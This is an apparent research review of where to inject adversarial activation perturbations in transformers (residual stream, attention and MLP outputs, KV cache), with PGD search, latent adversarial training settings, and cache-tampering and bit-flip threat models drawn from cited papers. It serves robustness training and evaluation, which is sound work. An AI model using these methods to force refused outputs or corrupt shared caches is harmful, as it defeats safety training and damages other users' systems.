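# Choosing where to inject adversarial perturbations inside a transformer

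## What can be perturbed inside a transformer, and why researchers do it

A large language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. To do this, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for every token. Anyone who runs the model on their own hardware can read and change these activations. An adversarial perturbation of activations is a vector, written δ, that a researcher or an attacker adds to them to make the model fail, for example by complying with a request it normally refuses or giving a wrong answer.

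The idea comes from image classifiers, where tiny changes to the pixels can flip the predicted label. Text can't be changed by such small amounts because tokens are discrete, and no token lies one per cent of the way from "cat" to "dog". Activations are continuous, so researchers can make small changes to them instead. But a transformer has several kinds of activation, at dozens of layers and at every token position, and researchers can inject δ into any of them.

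### One token through one layer

Most current open models are decoder-only transformers. Raschka, whose survey of their designs runs to April 2026, finds them structurally close to GPT-2 from 2019. The model first turns each token into a vector, its embedding. That vector is the start of the residual stream, a running vector hₜ that the model keeps for position t and that has anywhere from hundreds to tens of thousands of entries. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block (MLP, for multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. Neither block replaces hₜ. Each adds something to it:

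h′ₜ = hₜ + aₜ, where aₜ = Attention(Norm(h₁), …, Norm(hₜ))

h″ₜ = h′ₜ + mₜ, where mₜ = MLP(Norm(h′ₜ))

Here aₜ is the attention output, mₜ is the MLP output, and h″ₜ goes into the next layer as its hₜ. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into probabilities for the next token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as just the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and notes that whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it.

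A researcher can add δ to hₜ, aₜ or mₜ. The fourth injection site is the cached keys and values, which are inside the attention block.

Because the layer adds aₜ and mₜ to the residual stream, adding δ to mₜ gives h″ₜ + δ, the same result as adding δ to the stream after the layer. Likewise, adding δ to aₜ is the same as adding it to the stream halfway through the layer. If an attacker searches freely for the worst δ of a fixed length, perturbing the MLP output is therefore equivalent to perturbing the stream just after it. The two differ only when the choice of δ depends on the site, for example when the researcher scales the permitted length to the usual size of the signal there, or computes the direction of δ from that signal's own activations.

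The Norm in the equations rescales a vector to a standard size before the block uses it. The equations follow the common design ("pre-norm"), which normalises only the input of each block and leaves the stream itself free to grow. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the possible placements of Norm. In its pre-norm models, of up to 3.2 billion parameters, the variance of the stream grew exponentially with depth as training went on. A δ of fixed length is therefore much smaller relative to the stream in a late layer than in an early one.

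Some models also normalise a block's output. *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) lists OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 as normalising both inputs and outputs, although Raschka describes OLMo 2 as normalising only outputs. In all of these models, the output norm rescales a δ added before it but not one added after it. In this terminology, the attention output and MLP output are the vectors that reach the stream, after any such norm.

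### Keys, values and the cache

An attention block consists of several heads working in parallel. Each head multiplies the normalised stream at a position by three learned matrices, which yields a query qₜ, a key kₜ and a value vₜ. To update position t, the head takes the dot product of qₜ with the key of each position j, scales the scores and turns them into weights αₜⱼ that sum to one. It then mixes the values in those proportions:

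rₜ = Σ αₜⱼ vⱼ, over all j ≤ t

Another matrix maps rₜ back to the width of the stream, and aₜ is the sum of the resulting vectors over all heads. The condition j ≤ t is the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

Because of the mask, later text cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them. Generation has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in a single pass and fills the cache. In decoding, it produces the reply one token at a time, using the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens.

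A perturbation applied only during prefill can affect the whole reply. If someone adds δ to the residual stream at a prompt position, the keys and values computed from the altered stream go into the cache, and the model uses them to generate every token of the reply. But a δ added at the output of the last layer has no effect on the reply unless it is at the final prompt position, because no attention block remains to carry it forward.

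An attacker who writes to the cache changes kⱼ or vⱼ but leaves the residual stream at position j unchanged, so only tokens computed afterwards are affected. Changing the key alters how much weight position j gets when those tokens are computed, and changing the value alters what it contributes to them. Cached vectors also represent different things in different models. Raschka explains that grouped-query attention, now the standard arrangement, lets several heads share one set of keys and values, while DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention stores a compressed version and expands it on use. Editing one cached vector can therefore affect several heads at once.

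Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains that chat models, like all causal language models, continue a sequence of tokens, so a conversation has to become one sequence. A chat template does this by wrapping each message in special tokens that mark who is speaking, and it usually ends with a few tokens that open the assistant's turn. The final prompt position, the last token before the reply, therefore usually holds the same template token for every request rather than a word the user wrote. Hugging Face also warns that templates already contain the special tokens a model needs and that adding them again can hurt performance. In an injection experiment, a duplicated token causes a further problem because it shifts every position after it.

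### An injection as five choices

Specifying an injection takes five decisions: the site, the layer or layers, the position set, the budget and the objective.

The position set is the set of tokens at which δ may be nonzero. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) writes the perturbation as a table with one row per token and sets every row outside the chosen set to zero. The main options here are to perturb every position including the reply, only the prompt positions, or only the final prompt position.

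The budget ε is the maximum size of δ, usually measured by the L2 norm, the ordinary length of a vector. Attacks with the same ε may not be comparable if ε limits each token's vector in one and the whole table in another. If each of 100 positions may carry a vector of length ε, the total length can reach 10ε (√100 × ε), ten times the limit for an attack on one token. The same ε can also be large or small relative to the signal it perturbs. *Steerable by Design* (2026) reports typical residual-stream norms that differ by a factor of more than 500 between the models it attacked, so it sets each perturbation as a fraction of the model's median norm.

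Not everyone does this. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) applies the same absolute radius, 2.0, to models from the Ministral, Gemma and OLMo families, so the attack's strength very likely differs between families. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tried a distance measure that accounted for each neuron's spread and saw no clear difference in results. They concede that the size of a latent perturbation is hard to interpret or to choose in a principled way.

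### Searching for the worst perturbation

The usual search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Applied to activations it goes like this:

1. Start with δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Run the model with δ added at the chosen site, layer and positions, and compute the attacker's loss, a number that measures how probable the model finds some given reply.
3. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to δ, leaving the model's weights alone. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to δ raises the loss fastest.
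4. Move δ a short step along the gradient, or against it if the attacker wants the loss to fall.
5. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it back to length ε. Return to step 2.

In symbols, one round for an attacker who wants a higher loss is δ ← Π(δ + ηg). Here g is the gradient, η is the step size, and Π is the shrinking in step 5, which multiplies δ by ε/‖δ‖ whenever ‖δ‖ exceeds ε. Casper and colleagues also clip the perturbed activations to the range seen in the unperturbed batch, to keep the search out of irrelevant regions.

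To test whether a search as simple as PGD comes close to finding the worst case, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at distinct places but with very similar losses, which they took as evidence that an attacker who uses only gradients will rarely do much better. This is encouraging for activation attacks on language models but does not establish that the same holds for them, because the networks tested classified small images and the budget limited the change to each pixel. Recent recipes use few steps, with 8 in *Trusted Model Environment* and 16 in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026).

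The fifth choice is the objective, the loss that the search optimises. Let y be the safe reply to a prompt and ỹ an unwanted one, and let L be the usual loss, which is low when the model gives a reply high probability. An untargeted attack maximises L(y) to make the safe reply less likely, while a targeted attack minimises L(ỹ) to make a chosen unwanted reply more likely. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) introduced the targeted form to use what developers already know about a specific failure. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* combines the two by maximising L(y) − L(ỹ).

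The difference affects how to read a result. Once the refusal has become improbable, the model may comply, but it may also refuse in other words or produce gibberish, and the untargeted loss rises in every case. A count of harmful compliance fits the targeted attack much better. (Readers who compare papers should check the signs. Fu and Barez (2025), in *Same Question, Different Words*, print the two objectives with maximum and minimum exchanged, which makes sense only if their L stands for a likelihood.)

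### Three reasons to do it

Much of the work on optimised activation attacks serves latent adversarial training (LAT), which means fine-tuning a model to behave well while someone perturbs its activations. Split the model at the injection point into f, which computes the activations from the prompt x, and g, which computes the output from the activations. Casper and colleagues then train the weights θ of both parts to solve

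min over θ of Σ [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ]

where the sum runs over training examples. The inner maximum is the attack: PGD looks for the δ that hurts most on this example. The outer minimum is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights until the model gives y anyway. Mądry and colleagues had used the same formula with δ added to the input. In targeted LAT the attacker minimises L(ỹ) instead, and the outer step still trains the model on good behaviour. The inner search is expensive. He and colleagues estimate that eight PGD steps take about two-thirds of the computation.

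The attacker in this formula is a training device. Casper and colleagues want protection against failures that developers did not foresee, such as hidden triggers planted in the training data or new jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training). Ordinary text sets off all of these failures, and the threat they consider is "*not* an attacker that has access to the latent space". They reason that a failure that is hard to provoke by searching through texts may be easier to provoke by perturbing the model's activations, which represent concepts more directly. They also note that δ can produce some activations that no possible input would, and they count this as an advantage because it lets training cover failures for which nobody has found the text. Others have used the method for different purposes. Fu and Barez adapt it to keep answers stable when a user rephrases a question,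 and *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) trains on agreement with statements from a personality inventory.

A second reason is measurement. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compare the approach to safety engineering, where a building has to withstand more than its expected load. They study how vulnerable a model is when its weights are public or stolen, so that an attacker can edit its activations, and whether activation attacks can help evaluators anticipate vulnerability to text attacks that nobody has invented yet. As stand-ins for those future attacks, they used text attacks that the tested models had not met in training. Among 65 models trained to forget hazardous biology, those more vulnerable to activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to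 text attacks. They also tested nine models trained to refuse harmful requests, which were too few to show a reliable link.

In the third case, an attacker tampers with a running system, usually by altering its cache. Ganesh, Iyer and Ananthan (2025), in *Whose Narrative is it Anyway?*, assume an attacker who cannot change the weights or the prompt but can read and write cached keys and values in storage or in transit between pieces of hardware. Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *From Token Changes to Task Failures*, assume a much weaker attacker who can flip only one bit. Many serving systems keep a single copy of the keys and values for a system prompt that all users share, and another customer on the same graphics card might corrupt it by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory. Yamamoto and Matsuura simulated the flip in software and assumed that the attacker could choose which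 bit of a number to flip, so their study measures the damage a flip causes, not how hard it is to carry out. *HijackKV* (2026) reviews other ways of modifying a cache directly and notes that they require system-level access.

The best injection site depends on the purpose. An attacker who holds the weights will use whichever site works best, so a test for that threat should look for the strongest one. An evaluator who wants to predict text attacks needs an injection that separates robust models from fragile ones, which one that breaks every model completely can't do. LAT aims to improve how the model handles text afterwards, so an attack that succeeds in ways no text could imitate may waste training on the wrong problem. The tamperer has the least choice, since access determines the site, and must also avoid detection. Yamamoto and Matsuura count a flip that makes the replies incoherent as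 a failed attack because it reveals the fault.

Comparing sites and position sets therefore requires measuring strength, transfer and resemblance. Strength is how much the model's behaviour changes for a given budget. Researchers usually measure it by the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the perturbed model gives the response it was trained to refuse. Transfer is how well a result holds for other prompts, other models or text attacks. Resemblance is how close the perturbed activations come to a reachable state, which is one that some text would produce.

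Improving an attack on one measure often worsens it on another. A larger budget makes the attack stronger but tends to move the activations further from anything text produces. Fitting a separate δ to every prompt also makes the attack stronger, but such a δ has enough free parameters to force a particular answer out of the model, so getting that answer doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge or the tendency. Che and colleagues avoided this by optimising each attack to work on any prompt.

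Much of the evidence on where to intervene comes from steering vectors rather than optimised attacks. Steering vectors are fixed directions found without searching against a loss, usually by subtracting the average activations on one kind of text from those on another. At the same site, positions and budget, the worst possible δ does at least as much damage as any steering vector, because the steering vector is one of the candidates. A steering vector that works is therefore good evidence that a site is vulnerable, but a failed one is only weak evidence that the site is safe. Sites may also rank differently under steering than they do once PGD has searched each of them.

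## Perturbing the residual stream

Researchers usually add δ to the residual stream between layers. Nearly all the evidence about this site comes from PGD attacks they ran to train models, so it bears more on which injections are useful for training than on which do the most damage.

### Where the change goes

Suppose a researcher adds δ to the stream after layer 10, at the fifth token of a 20-token prompt, and touches nothing else. The stream at token 5 enters layer 11 as h + δ. The skip connection, the path that carries the stream past each block while the block adds its output, passes δ on unaltered. Layer 11's attention block and MLP also compute their outputs from the altered stream, so they add something different from what they would have added. Write Δaₖ and Δmₖ for those differences in layer k. After the last layer, L, the stream at token 5 differs from its clean value by

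δ + Σ (Δaₖ + Δmₖ), over k = 11, …, L

Because of the causal mask, tokens 1 to 4 never change. Tokens 6 to 20 change from layer 11 onwards, because that layer computes token 5's key and value from the altered stream and the later tokens attend to them. Attention can reach any distance back, so the change reaches tokens 6 and 20 in the same layer. From layer 12 it also arrives indirectly, through the tokens in between, whose keys and values now differ. δ is not added to the later tokens' streams, which change only because the blocks' outputs change.

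The perturbation affects the reply through the cache, but only in layers 11 and above. The cached keys and values of layers 1 to 10 are unchanged because the model computes them before the injection point.

Undoing the change at the final position alone therefore does not undo the attack. He and colleagues proved a version of this for classifiers that take their verdict from the last token. Their defence is a small learned correction to the stream. Suppose it restores the last position almost perfectly but leaves a change Δₜ at each attacked position t before it. In the next layer, the attention head's output at the last position is still wrong by at least

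‖Σ αₜ W Δₜ‖ − E

where αₜ is the attention weight on position t, W is the matrix that produces values, and E collects the shifts in the attention weights and the error left at the last position. The bound guarantees damage only when the first term is larger than E, and an attack that moves the keys a lot can make E large too.

He and colleagues also tested this on a film-review classifier built from Pythia-1.4B. They attacked it with GCG, which swaps tokens in a suffix until the model fails. The attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time when they applied the correction only to the last token, and 26 per cent when they applied it to the last 20 tokens. Correcting a late layer also worked badly, which they attributed to the change having already passed through many layers. Although these attacks altered text rather than activations, a change to the residual stream spreads by the same routes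 whatever caused it.

### A fixed-size change in a growing stream

Each block normalises the stream before using it, so what matters to the block is the size of δ relative to the stream. In RMSNorm, a common version, and leaving out its learned scaling of each entry,

Norm(h) = √d · h / ‖h‖

where d is the number of entries. The output always has length √d. For a small δ, the block's input changes by approximately

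Norm(h + δ) − Norm(h) ≈ (√d / ‖h‖) · δ⊥

where δ⊥ is the part of δ at right angles to h. The part of δ that points along h only makes the stream longer or shorter, and the norm removes it.

For a stream with 4,096 entries, the normalised vector has length 64. If the stream has norm 50, a δ of length 5 at right angles to it shifts the block's input by about 6.4 and turns it by 5.7 degrees. If the stream has norm 200, the same δ shifts the input by about 1.6 and turns it by 1.4 degrees, so an attacker would need a δ of length 20 to get the original effect. The two norms are illustrative, but Kim and colleagues measured growth with depth in their pre-norm models.

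The same arithmetic applies to a δ already in the stream. If a researcher injects a δ of length 5 where the norm is 50, its length is still 5 where the norm reaches 200, so the blocks there receive it at a quarter of its earlier strength. By then δ has also changed the outputs of the blocks in between, and those changes may matter more than δ itself.

At a given ε, an early injection is larger relative to the stream than a late one, and more layers can amplify it. More layers can also remove it, so early injection is not always better. An experiment that uses the same ε at every layer can't separate the effect of relative size from the effect of depth. He and colleagues avoid part of this problem in their LAT baseline by sweeping the layer and the radius together.

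Scaling ε to the norm of the stream would still treat all directions alike, although activations vary much more along some directions than others. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to correct for this while training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget the Harry Potter books. They rescaled the directions to have equal spread, limited the size of the perturbation in the rescaled space, and converted it back before adding it to the stream. When the prompt included a summary of the series, adding LAT with the ordinary limit had cut their measure of remaining familiarity from 0.116 to 0.039, but with the rescaled limit it cut the measure only from 0.130 to 0.119. General knowledge held up better with the rescaled limit, where LAT raised the MMLU score by 0.8 points, than with the ordinary limit, where LAT lowered it by 1.7. They also switched to training a small set of added weights in the second experiment,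 so the rescaling may not account for the whole difference.

### Why the residual stream became the default

Latent adversarial training requires splitting the model in two, which is easy between layers because the later layers receive only the residual streams at all positions. Fu and Barez write the model as layers 1 to l, then the addition of δ, then layers l + 1 to L. An attack on the word embeddings is the special case that adds δ before the first layer. Splitting at an attention output is messier because the rest of the stream passes around it.

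The residual stream is also a general place to perturb. Any change an attacker makes to the text or earlier in the model affects later layers only by changing the streams that reach them. A δ with no size limit, applied at every position, could therefore reproduce the effect. If its size is limited, it may not be able to, because a small change to one early block can grow into a large change to the stream.

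Casper and colleagues cite this generality when they compare their method with earlier work by Kitada and Iyatomi, who perturbed attention representations in much smaller, roughly BERT-sized models. Casper's team swept across layers for the best combination of ordinary and robust performance and chose relatively early ones, layer 3 of 24 in a text classifier and layer 4 of 32 in Llama-2-7B-chat.

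Other methods perturb the residual stream without searching for a worst case. *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) describes a training method that adds a normalised random vector to the hidden activation of a chosen layer and fine-tunes the model to still give its original response. This is a much weaker test than PGD. In a stream with 4,096 entries, a random vector typically has only about one sixty-fourth of its length along any given direction, so it rarely pushes hard in the direction that would make the model fail. Casper and colleagues used random perturbations of the same size as a control, and LAT at its best layer usually gave a better trade-off between clean and robust performance.

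### The comparison with queries, keys and values

Casper and colleagues also tried perturbing queries, keys and values in Llama-2-7B-chat, but "consistently found the best results from perturbing the residual stream directly". They report this result only in that sentence, with no table and no explanation of how they matched the perturbation budgets. The matching matters because queries, keys and values can have quite different norms from the residual stream.

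The site with the "best results" in this experiment is the one that produced the best model after training. They fine-tuned the model on 10,000 desirable examples while perturbing it, then measured the finished model's loss on held-out desirable text, on undesirable text and on trojans, which are keywords they had earlier trained the model to answer with a fixed string of nonsense. They did not report which site made the attack itself strongest.

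A site where PGD does a lot of damage could be a poor one for training. Sheshadri and colleagues added LAT to RMU, an unlearning method that pushes a chosen layer's activations on hazardous text towards a random vector. When they attacked two layers before that layer, they had to use a smaller ε, because otherwise the attack kept the model from unlearning at all.

The experiment was also narrow, using one model and an untargeted attack. On one of its two datasets, the published results for forgetting undesirable text fell almost on a single line, whether training perturbed the embeddings, perturbed the residual stream or added random noise. Different injection sites would probably have been hard to tell apart on that measure too.

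The transformer's structure gives some reason to expect perturbations of the residual stream to work well. A δ added after layer 4 changes the queries, keys and values of layer 5 and every later layer, as well as the inputs of all the later MLPs. A perturbation of layer 5's queries, keys and values affects the rest of the network only through that layer's attention block. But an attacker who perturbs them directly can change each one independently, which a single δ in the stream can't do because fixed matrices compute all three from the same vector. Each attack can make changes the other can't, so only measurement can show which is stronger at a comparable budget.

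So the sentence is modest evidence for training on the residual stream, but almost none about which site is most vulnerable. A useful test would be to run PGD at each site in the same layer and at the same positions, with ε set to the same fraction of each signal's usual norm, and report the attacker's loss before any training. Sheshadri and colleagues perturbed only the residual stream and named other ways of attacking internal representations as future work.

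### From one layer to four

Sheshadri and colleagues found that perturbing the stream at several layers, each with its own ε, typically worked better than perturbing it at one. After some experimenting, they chose four layers spaced evenly through the network. In 32-layer Llama models, they used layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 to train against jailbreaks, and layers 4, 12, 20 and 28 to remove backdoors. They perturbed only the prompt positions, because the attacker and the model were optimising for different replies.

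Each perturbation after the first is added to a stream that earlier ones have already altered, so the best choice for each of the four depends on the others. PGD therefore optimises them jointly. One backward pass computes the gradients for all four, and the search then updates each within its own budget. This means an early δ can move the stream to a state where a later δ has more effect. Perturbations found separately and then added together might overshoot or partly cancel.

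Separate budgets also let the attacker make a larger total change. If each δ has length ε and we ignore the blocks' responses, the skip connection adds the perturbations together, so the total change after the fourth injection has length 4ε if they all point the same way and 2ε if they are at right angles to each other. The blocks' responses can make it larger or smaller.

This complicates the claim that four layers work better than one. An attacker with four perturbations can always set three of them to zero, so the worst case over four layers is at least as bad as the worst case at any one of them with the same ε. The improvement could come from spreading the attack across layers or from allowing a larger total perturbation. Sheshadri and colleagues swept ε in every experiment, which may have made the comparison with the single-layer attack fair, but they published neither the single-layer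 results nor their chosen values of ε.

Spreading the perturbation across layers could well help in itself, because a model that is always perturbed at layer 8 might learn to filter out unusual activity just after that layer and remain fragile everywhere else. Perturbing four layers makes that shortcut harder to learn. This explanation is plausible, but nobody in these studies tested it. Perturbing four layers also wasn't always best in Sheshadri and colleagues' own work. When they combined LAT with RMU, they got the best results by attacking the layer immediately before the one that RMU targets.

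### Settings in 2026

Two 2026 papers use the four-site design, both on the 42-layer Gemma-2-9B. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* trains a LAT model as a baseline for a different defence. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses LAT to stop a model from repeating private information. He et al., whose models are classifiers, still perturb a single layer in their LAT baseline.

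| Paper | Model | Where δ enters | ε | PGD steps | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* | Gemma-2-9B | embedding, layers 8, 16, 24 | 6.0 | 16 | 0.001 |
| *Trusted Model Environment* | Gemma-2-9B | layers 8, 19, 29, 38 | 2.0 | 8 | 0.001 |
| He and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | layer 4 | 1.0 | 8 | ε/5 |

Recipes now routinely perturb the residual stream with 8 to 16 steps of PGD under an L2 budget. Other settings vary a lot, even for the same model. In Gemma-2-9B, the last injection comes 57 per cent of the way through the network in one recipe and 90 per cent in the other. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses the same list of layers for all four of its models, whereas *Trusted Model Environment* places the layers at about 20, 45, 70 and 90 per cent of each model's depth. Choosing layers by relative depth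 is easier to defend, since layer 24 can be near the end of one model and near the middle of another.

Both papers give a single ε for all four sites. If the stream's norm grows with depth, the earliest perturbation is the largest relative to the stream, and the last may have little effect. *Trusted Model Environment* reports an extensive grid search over its settings, so its values have some empirical support for its own task. But it doesn't show results by layer or by ε, so readers can't tell which choices mattered.

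The step sizes may also be too small for ε to limit these attacks. If each step moves every entry of δ by 0.001, as an update based on the sign of the gradient would, one token's vector in a stream with 4,096 entries moves by 0.064 per step. Starting from zero, it reaches a length of about 0.5 after 8 steps and 1.0 after 16, well short of limits of 2.0 and 6.0. If the update multiplies the raw gradient by 0.001 instead, the gradient would need an average length of 250 to reach 2.0 in 8 steps. If ε limits all positions together, however, the sign-based attack would reach 2.0 on its fourth step with 100 tokens. The two papers' descriptions of their settings don't specify the update rule or whether ε applies per token, so the strength of the attack may depend on the step size and the number of steps rather than on ε.

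The baseline from He and colleagues avoids this problem. Each step divides the gradient by its length and moves by ε/5, so eight steps can cover 1.6ε, enough to reach the edge of the budget.

Their settings also suggest that no single layer is right for a given model. For their variant of LAT, which trains only the small correction to the stream, they attacked Pythia-1.4B at layer 4 for film reviews, layer 12 for spam detection and layer 18 for a password-matching task. Casper and colleagues had already warned that LAT is sensitive to the choice of layer, and Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all affected their results. A researcher who copies four layers and an ε from a published recipe is therefore using values tuned for another model, another task or both.

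## Perturbing attention and MLP outputs

Instead of perturbing the residual stream between layers, a researcher can perturb the output of a single attention or MLP block. Adding a vector to either output is equivalent to adding it at a corresponding point on the stream, so for additive perturbations these sites offer less choice than they seem to. Published comparisons report large differences between sites, but nearly all of them also varied something other than the site. Most of this evidence comes from steering vectors and activation swaps, not from PGD.

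### Every added vector lands on the stream

A standard pre-norm layer adds the attention output a to the incoming stream h to get h′, then adds the MLP output m to get h″. Adding δ to m is therefore the same as adding it to the stream at the layer's exit, since both give h″ + δ. Nothing else in the layer uses m, so the next layer computes the same queries, keys and values in either case.

If the researcher adds δ to the attention output instead, the stream between the two blocks becomes h′ + δ, just as if δ had gone into the stream right before the MLP. The MLP reads this altered stream, so the layer's exit is

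h′ + δ + MLP(Norm(h′ + δ))

Adding δ to the attention output differs from adding it to the MLP output only in that δ also changes what the MLP computes. Adding δ at the layer's input changes what the attention block computes as well.

An additive attack can therefore act at a layer's entry, between its attention and MLP blocks, or at its exit. Since the exit of one layer is the entry of the next, a 32-layer model has 65 distinct places to add a perturbation. This count already covers the attention and MLP outputs.

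The equivalence also holds for the search for δ. A small change to m changes the loss exactly as much as the same change to h″, so the two gradients are equal. Two PGD runs, one at each site, with the same starting point, step size and ε will take the same steps and end at the same δ, apart from rounding. If the MLP output appears more vulnerable than the stream just after it at the same ε, either the code has a bug or something besides the site has changed.

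Other edits to a block also amount to adding a vector to the stream, but that vector may not be the δ the researcher chose. In the table, Wⱼ is the part of the attention block's output matrix for head j, and a star marks a vector taken from another run of the model.

| Edit | What it adds to the stream |
|---|---|
| Add δ to the MLP output | δ, at the layer's exit |
| Add δ to the attention output | δ, just before the MLP |
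| Add δ to the output of head j | Wⱼδ, just before the MLP |
| Replace the MLP output m with m* | m* − m, at the exit |
| Replace the stream h″ with h* | h* − h″, at the exit |
| Add δ to a raw MLP output m, ahead of an output norm | Norm(m + δ) − Norm(m), at the exit |

### Before or after the attention block

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) tested how much it matters whether a vector is added at a layer's entry or between its attention and MLP blocks, using the last layer of two models. They trained a single vector by reinforcement learning to improve the model's maths and added it to the residual stream at every token position, rather than using an attack or an ordinary steering vector.

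In the last layer, a vector added after the attention block can improve accuracy as much as one added at the layer's entry, provided it is trained for that site. Vectors trained there did as well as the originals in both Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with average accuracies of 38.8 and 19.9 per cent. Reusing the vector trained for the layer's entry lost part of the gain, with Qwen keeping a little over half of it and Llama about 70 per cent.

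In Qwen, one attention head accounted for the missing part of the gain. Feeding the vector to that head's value projection alone recovered it. Attention weights sum to one, so if every position's value shifts by the same vector, the weighted average shifts by that vector too, whatever the weights are. The head's contribution to the residual stream therefore changes by a fixed vector, which a vector trained for the site after attention can include.

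This shortcut depends on adding the same vector to every token. PGD usually gives each token its own δ, and the attention weights then determine how the shifts combine, so retraining might not close the gap as well. Sinii and colleagues don't describe a limit on the vector's length, and such a limit could favour one injection site over another.

Skipping the MLP as well reduced the accuracy gain further. In Qwen, a vector trained for the last layer's output improved accuracy less than one trained for its input. At the output, δ can only shift the next-token scores directly, because no later block processes it.

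Whether steering acts mainly through attention or the MLP also depends on the behaviour. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) found that freezing the attention weights at their unsteered levels made little difference to a steering vector for refusal. Removing the vector from the inputs to the value projections weakened steering more than removing it from the inputs to the MLPs, and accounted for 73.4 per cent of the loss from freezing the values altogether. So refusal steering seems to act largely through attention values, whereas the maths vector in Qwen acted mostly through the MLP. This should still matter little when choosing between neighbouring sites in the middle of a deep model, because an injection after one attention block reaches all the later ones.

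### Ten per cent of what?

Equivalent sites most often give different results because their perturbation budgets differ in absolute size. Suppose the stream has norm 100, the attention output has norm 10, and a researcher allows perturbations of up to 10 per cent of the norm at each site. The stream attack can then use a δ of length 10, but the attention attack can only use a δ of length 1. Both are added to a stream of norm about 100. If each δ is at right angles to the stream, the first turns it by 5.7 degrees and the second by 0.6. The stream will look far more vulnerable, but only because its budget was ten times larger.

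Relative budgets are well justified within a single site. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) sets the length of each steering vector to a fraction of the current activation's norm, token by token, so that a given setting is comparable across layers and models. The same rule makes settings less comparable between a block's output and the residual stream, because it gives different budgets to vectors that are added to the same residual stream, and an attacker who has the weights has no reason to use the smaller budget.

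*Exploring Diverse Generation Paths via Inference-Time Stiefel Activation Steering* (Zhu, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of site can matter. To make a model's answers more varied, its method generates several in parallel and, at each token, adds vectors that push their activations apart. Zhu, Cheung and colleagues tested the method at two sites in Gemma-1.1-2B-it. They had the model write test cases for programs and measured the share of program lines that 20 test cases together covered. The first site was the attention heads' output just before the output matrix. They describe the second as the MLP output in the text but as the residual stream in the results table. The ranges below run over five sampling temperatures.

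| Strength C | Heads' output | MLP output or residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7–12% | 31–34% |
| 0.5 | 33–40% | 0–0.05% |

The second site performs much better than the first at the lower strength, but its performance drops sharply at the higher one, where only about a quarter of the test cases were valid code. Zhu and colleagues conclude that attention is the more robust place to intervene, and suggest that later computation can compensate for a change made before the output matrix.

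Unequal budgets explain the pattern at least as well. Each added vector has length √C times the spectral norm of the activations at that site, which is the largest factor by which the matrix of all 20 activations can stretch a vector. If the 20 activations are nearly alike, this norm is about √20 times the length of one of them, so the added vector is 1.4 times as long as the activation at C = 0.1 and 3.2 times as long at C = 0.5. Adding a vector 3.2 times as long as the stream's activation would disrupt almost any computation, but adding one 3.2 times as long as the heads' output may change the stream only moderately. That would also explain why the attention site at the higher strength performed about as well as the other site at the lower one.

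The paper describes the second site both as the MLP output and as the stream after it, and this ambiguity matters for the same reason. Adding a given vector at either point has the same effect, but the method computes the length and direction of its vectors from the activations at the site, and the two points have different activations. The data also have problems. The second site's results at C = 0.1 are identical in every column for temperatures 1.0 and 0.8, and the comparison lists a line coverage of zero for ordinary sampling at temperature 1.0, where the main results give 5.36 per cent. The experiment shows that the two sites need different settings of C, but it can't show which is more sensitive to a perturbation of a given size.

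### A different direction at each site

Fixing the absolute length of δ removes the budget problem, but steering experiments usually also compute a new direction at each site. Bianco and Shiller (2026) did this with Gemma-2-9B-it in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*. They asked the model to choose 1, 2 or 3 to maximise its points, and told it that choosing 3 would bring pain or that choosing 2 would bring pleasure. They measured its preference for 2 over 3 as the difference between the two options' logits, the scores from which the model computes token probabilities. Without steering, the difference was 1.25.

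At each site, they subtracted the average activation on pain prompts from the average on pleasure prompts and scaled the result to length one. They then added or subtracted this vector, multiplied by up to 200, at the final prompt position.

| Site | Largest rise in margin | Largest fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 14 | +2.00 | −2.19 |
| Residual stream after layer 15 | +0.94 | −1.56 |

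Bianco and Shiller conclude that late attention outputs are a particularly effective place to control the decision. They analysed only the first 16 of the model's 42 layers, so "late" here means about a third of the way through. The stream after layer 14 is a closer comparison, because only that layer's MLP separates it from the attention output. Steering the stream there at ±200 moved the margin by +1.19 and −1.03, so the attention output still had roughly twice the effect.

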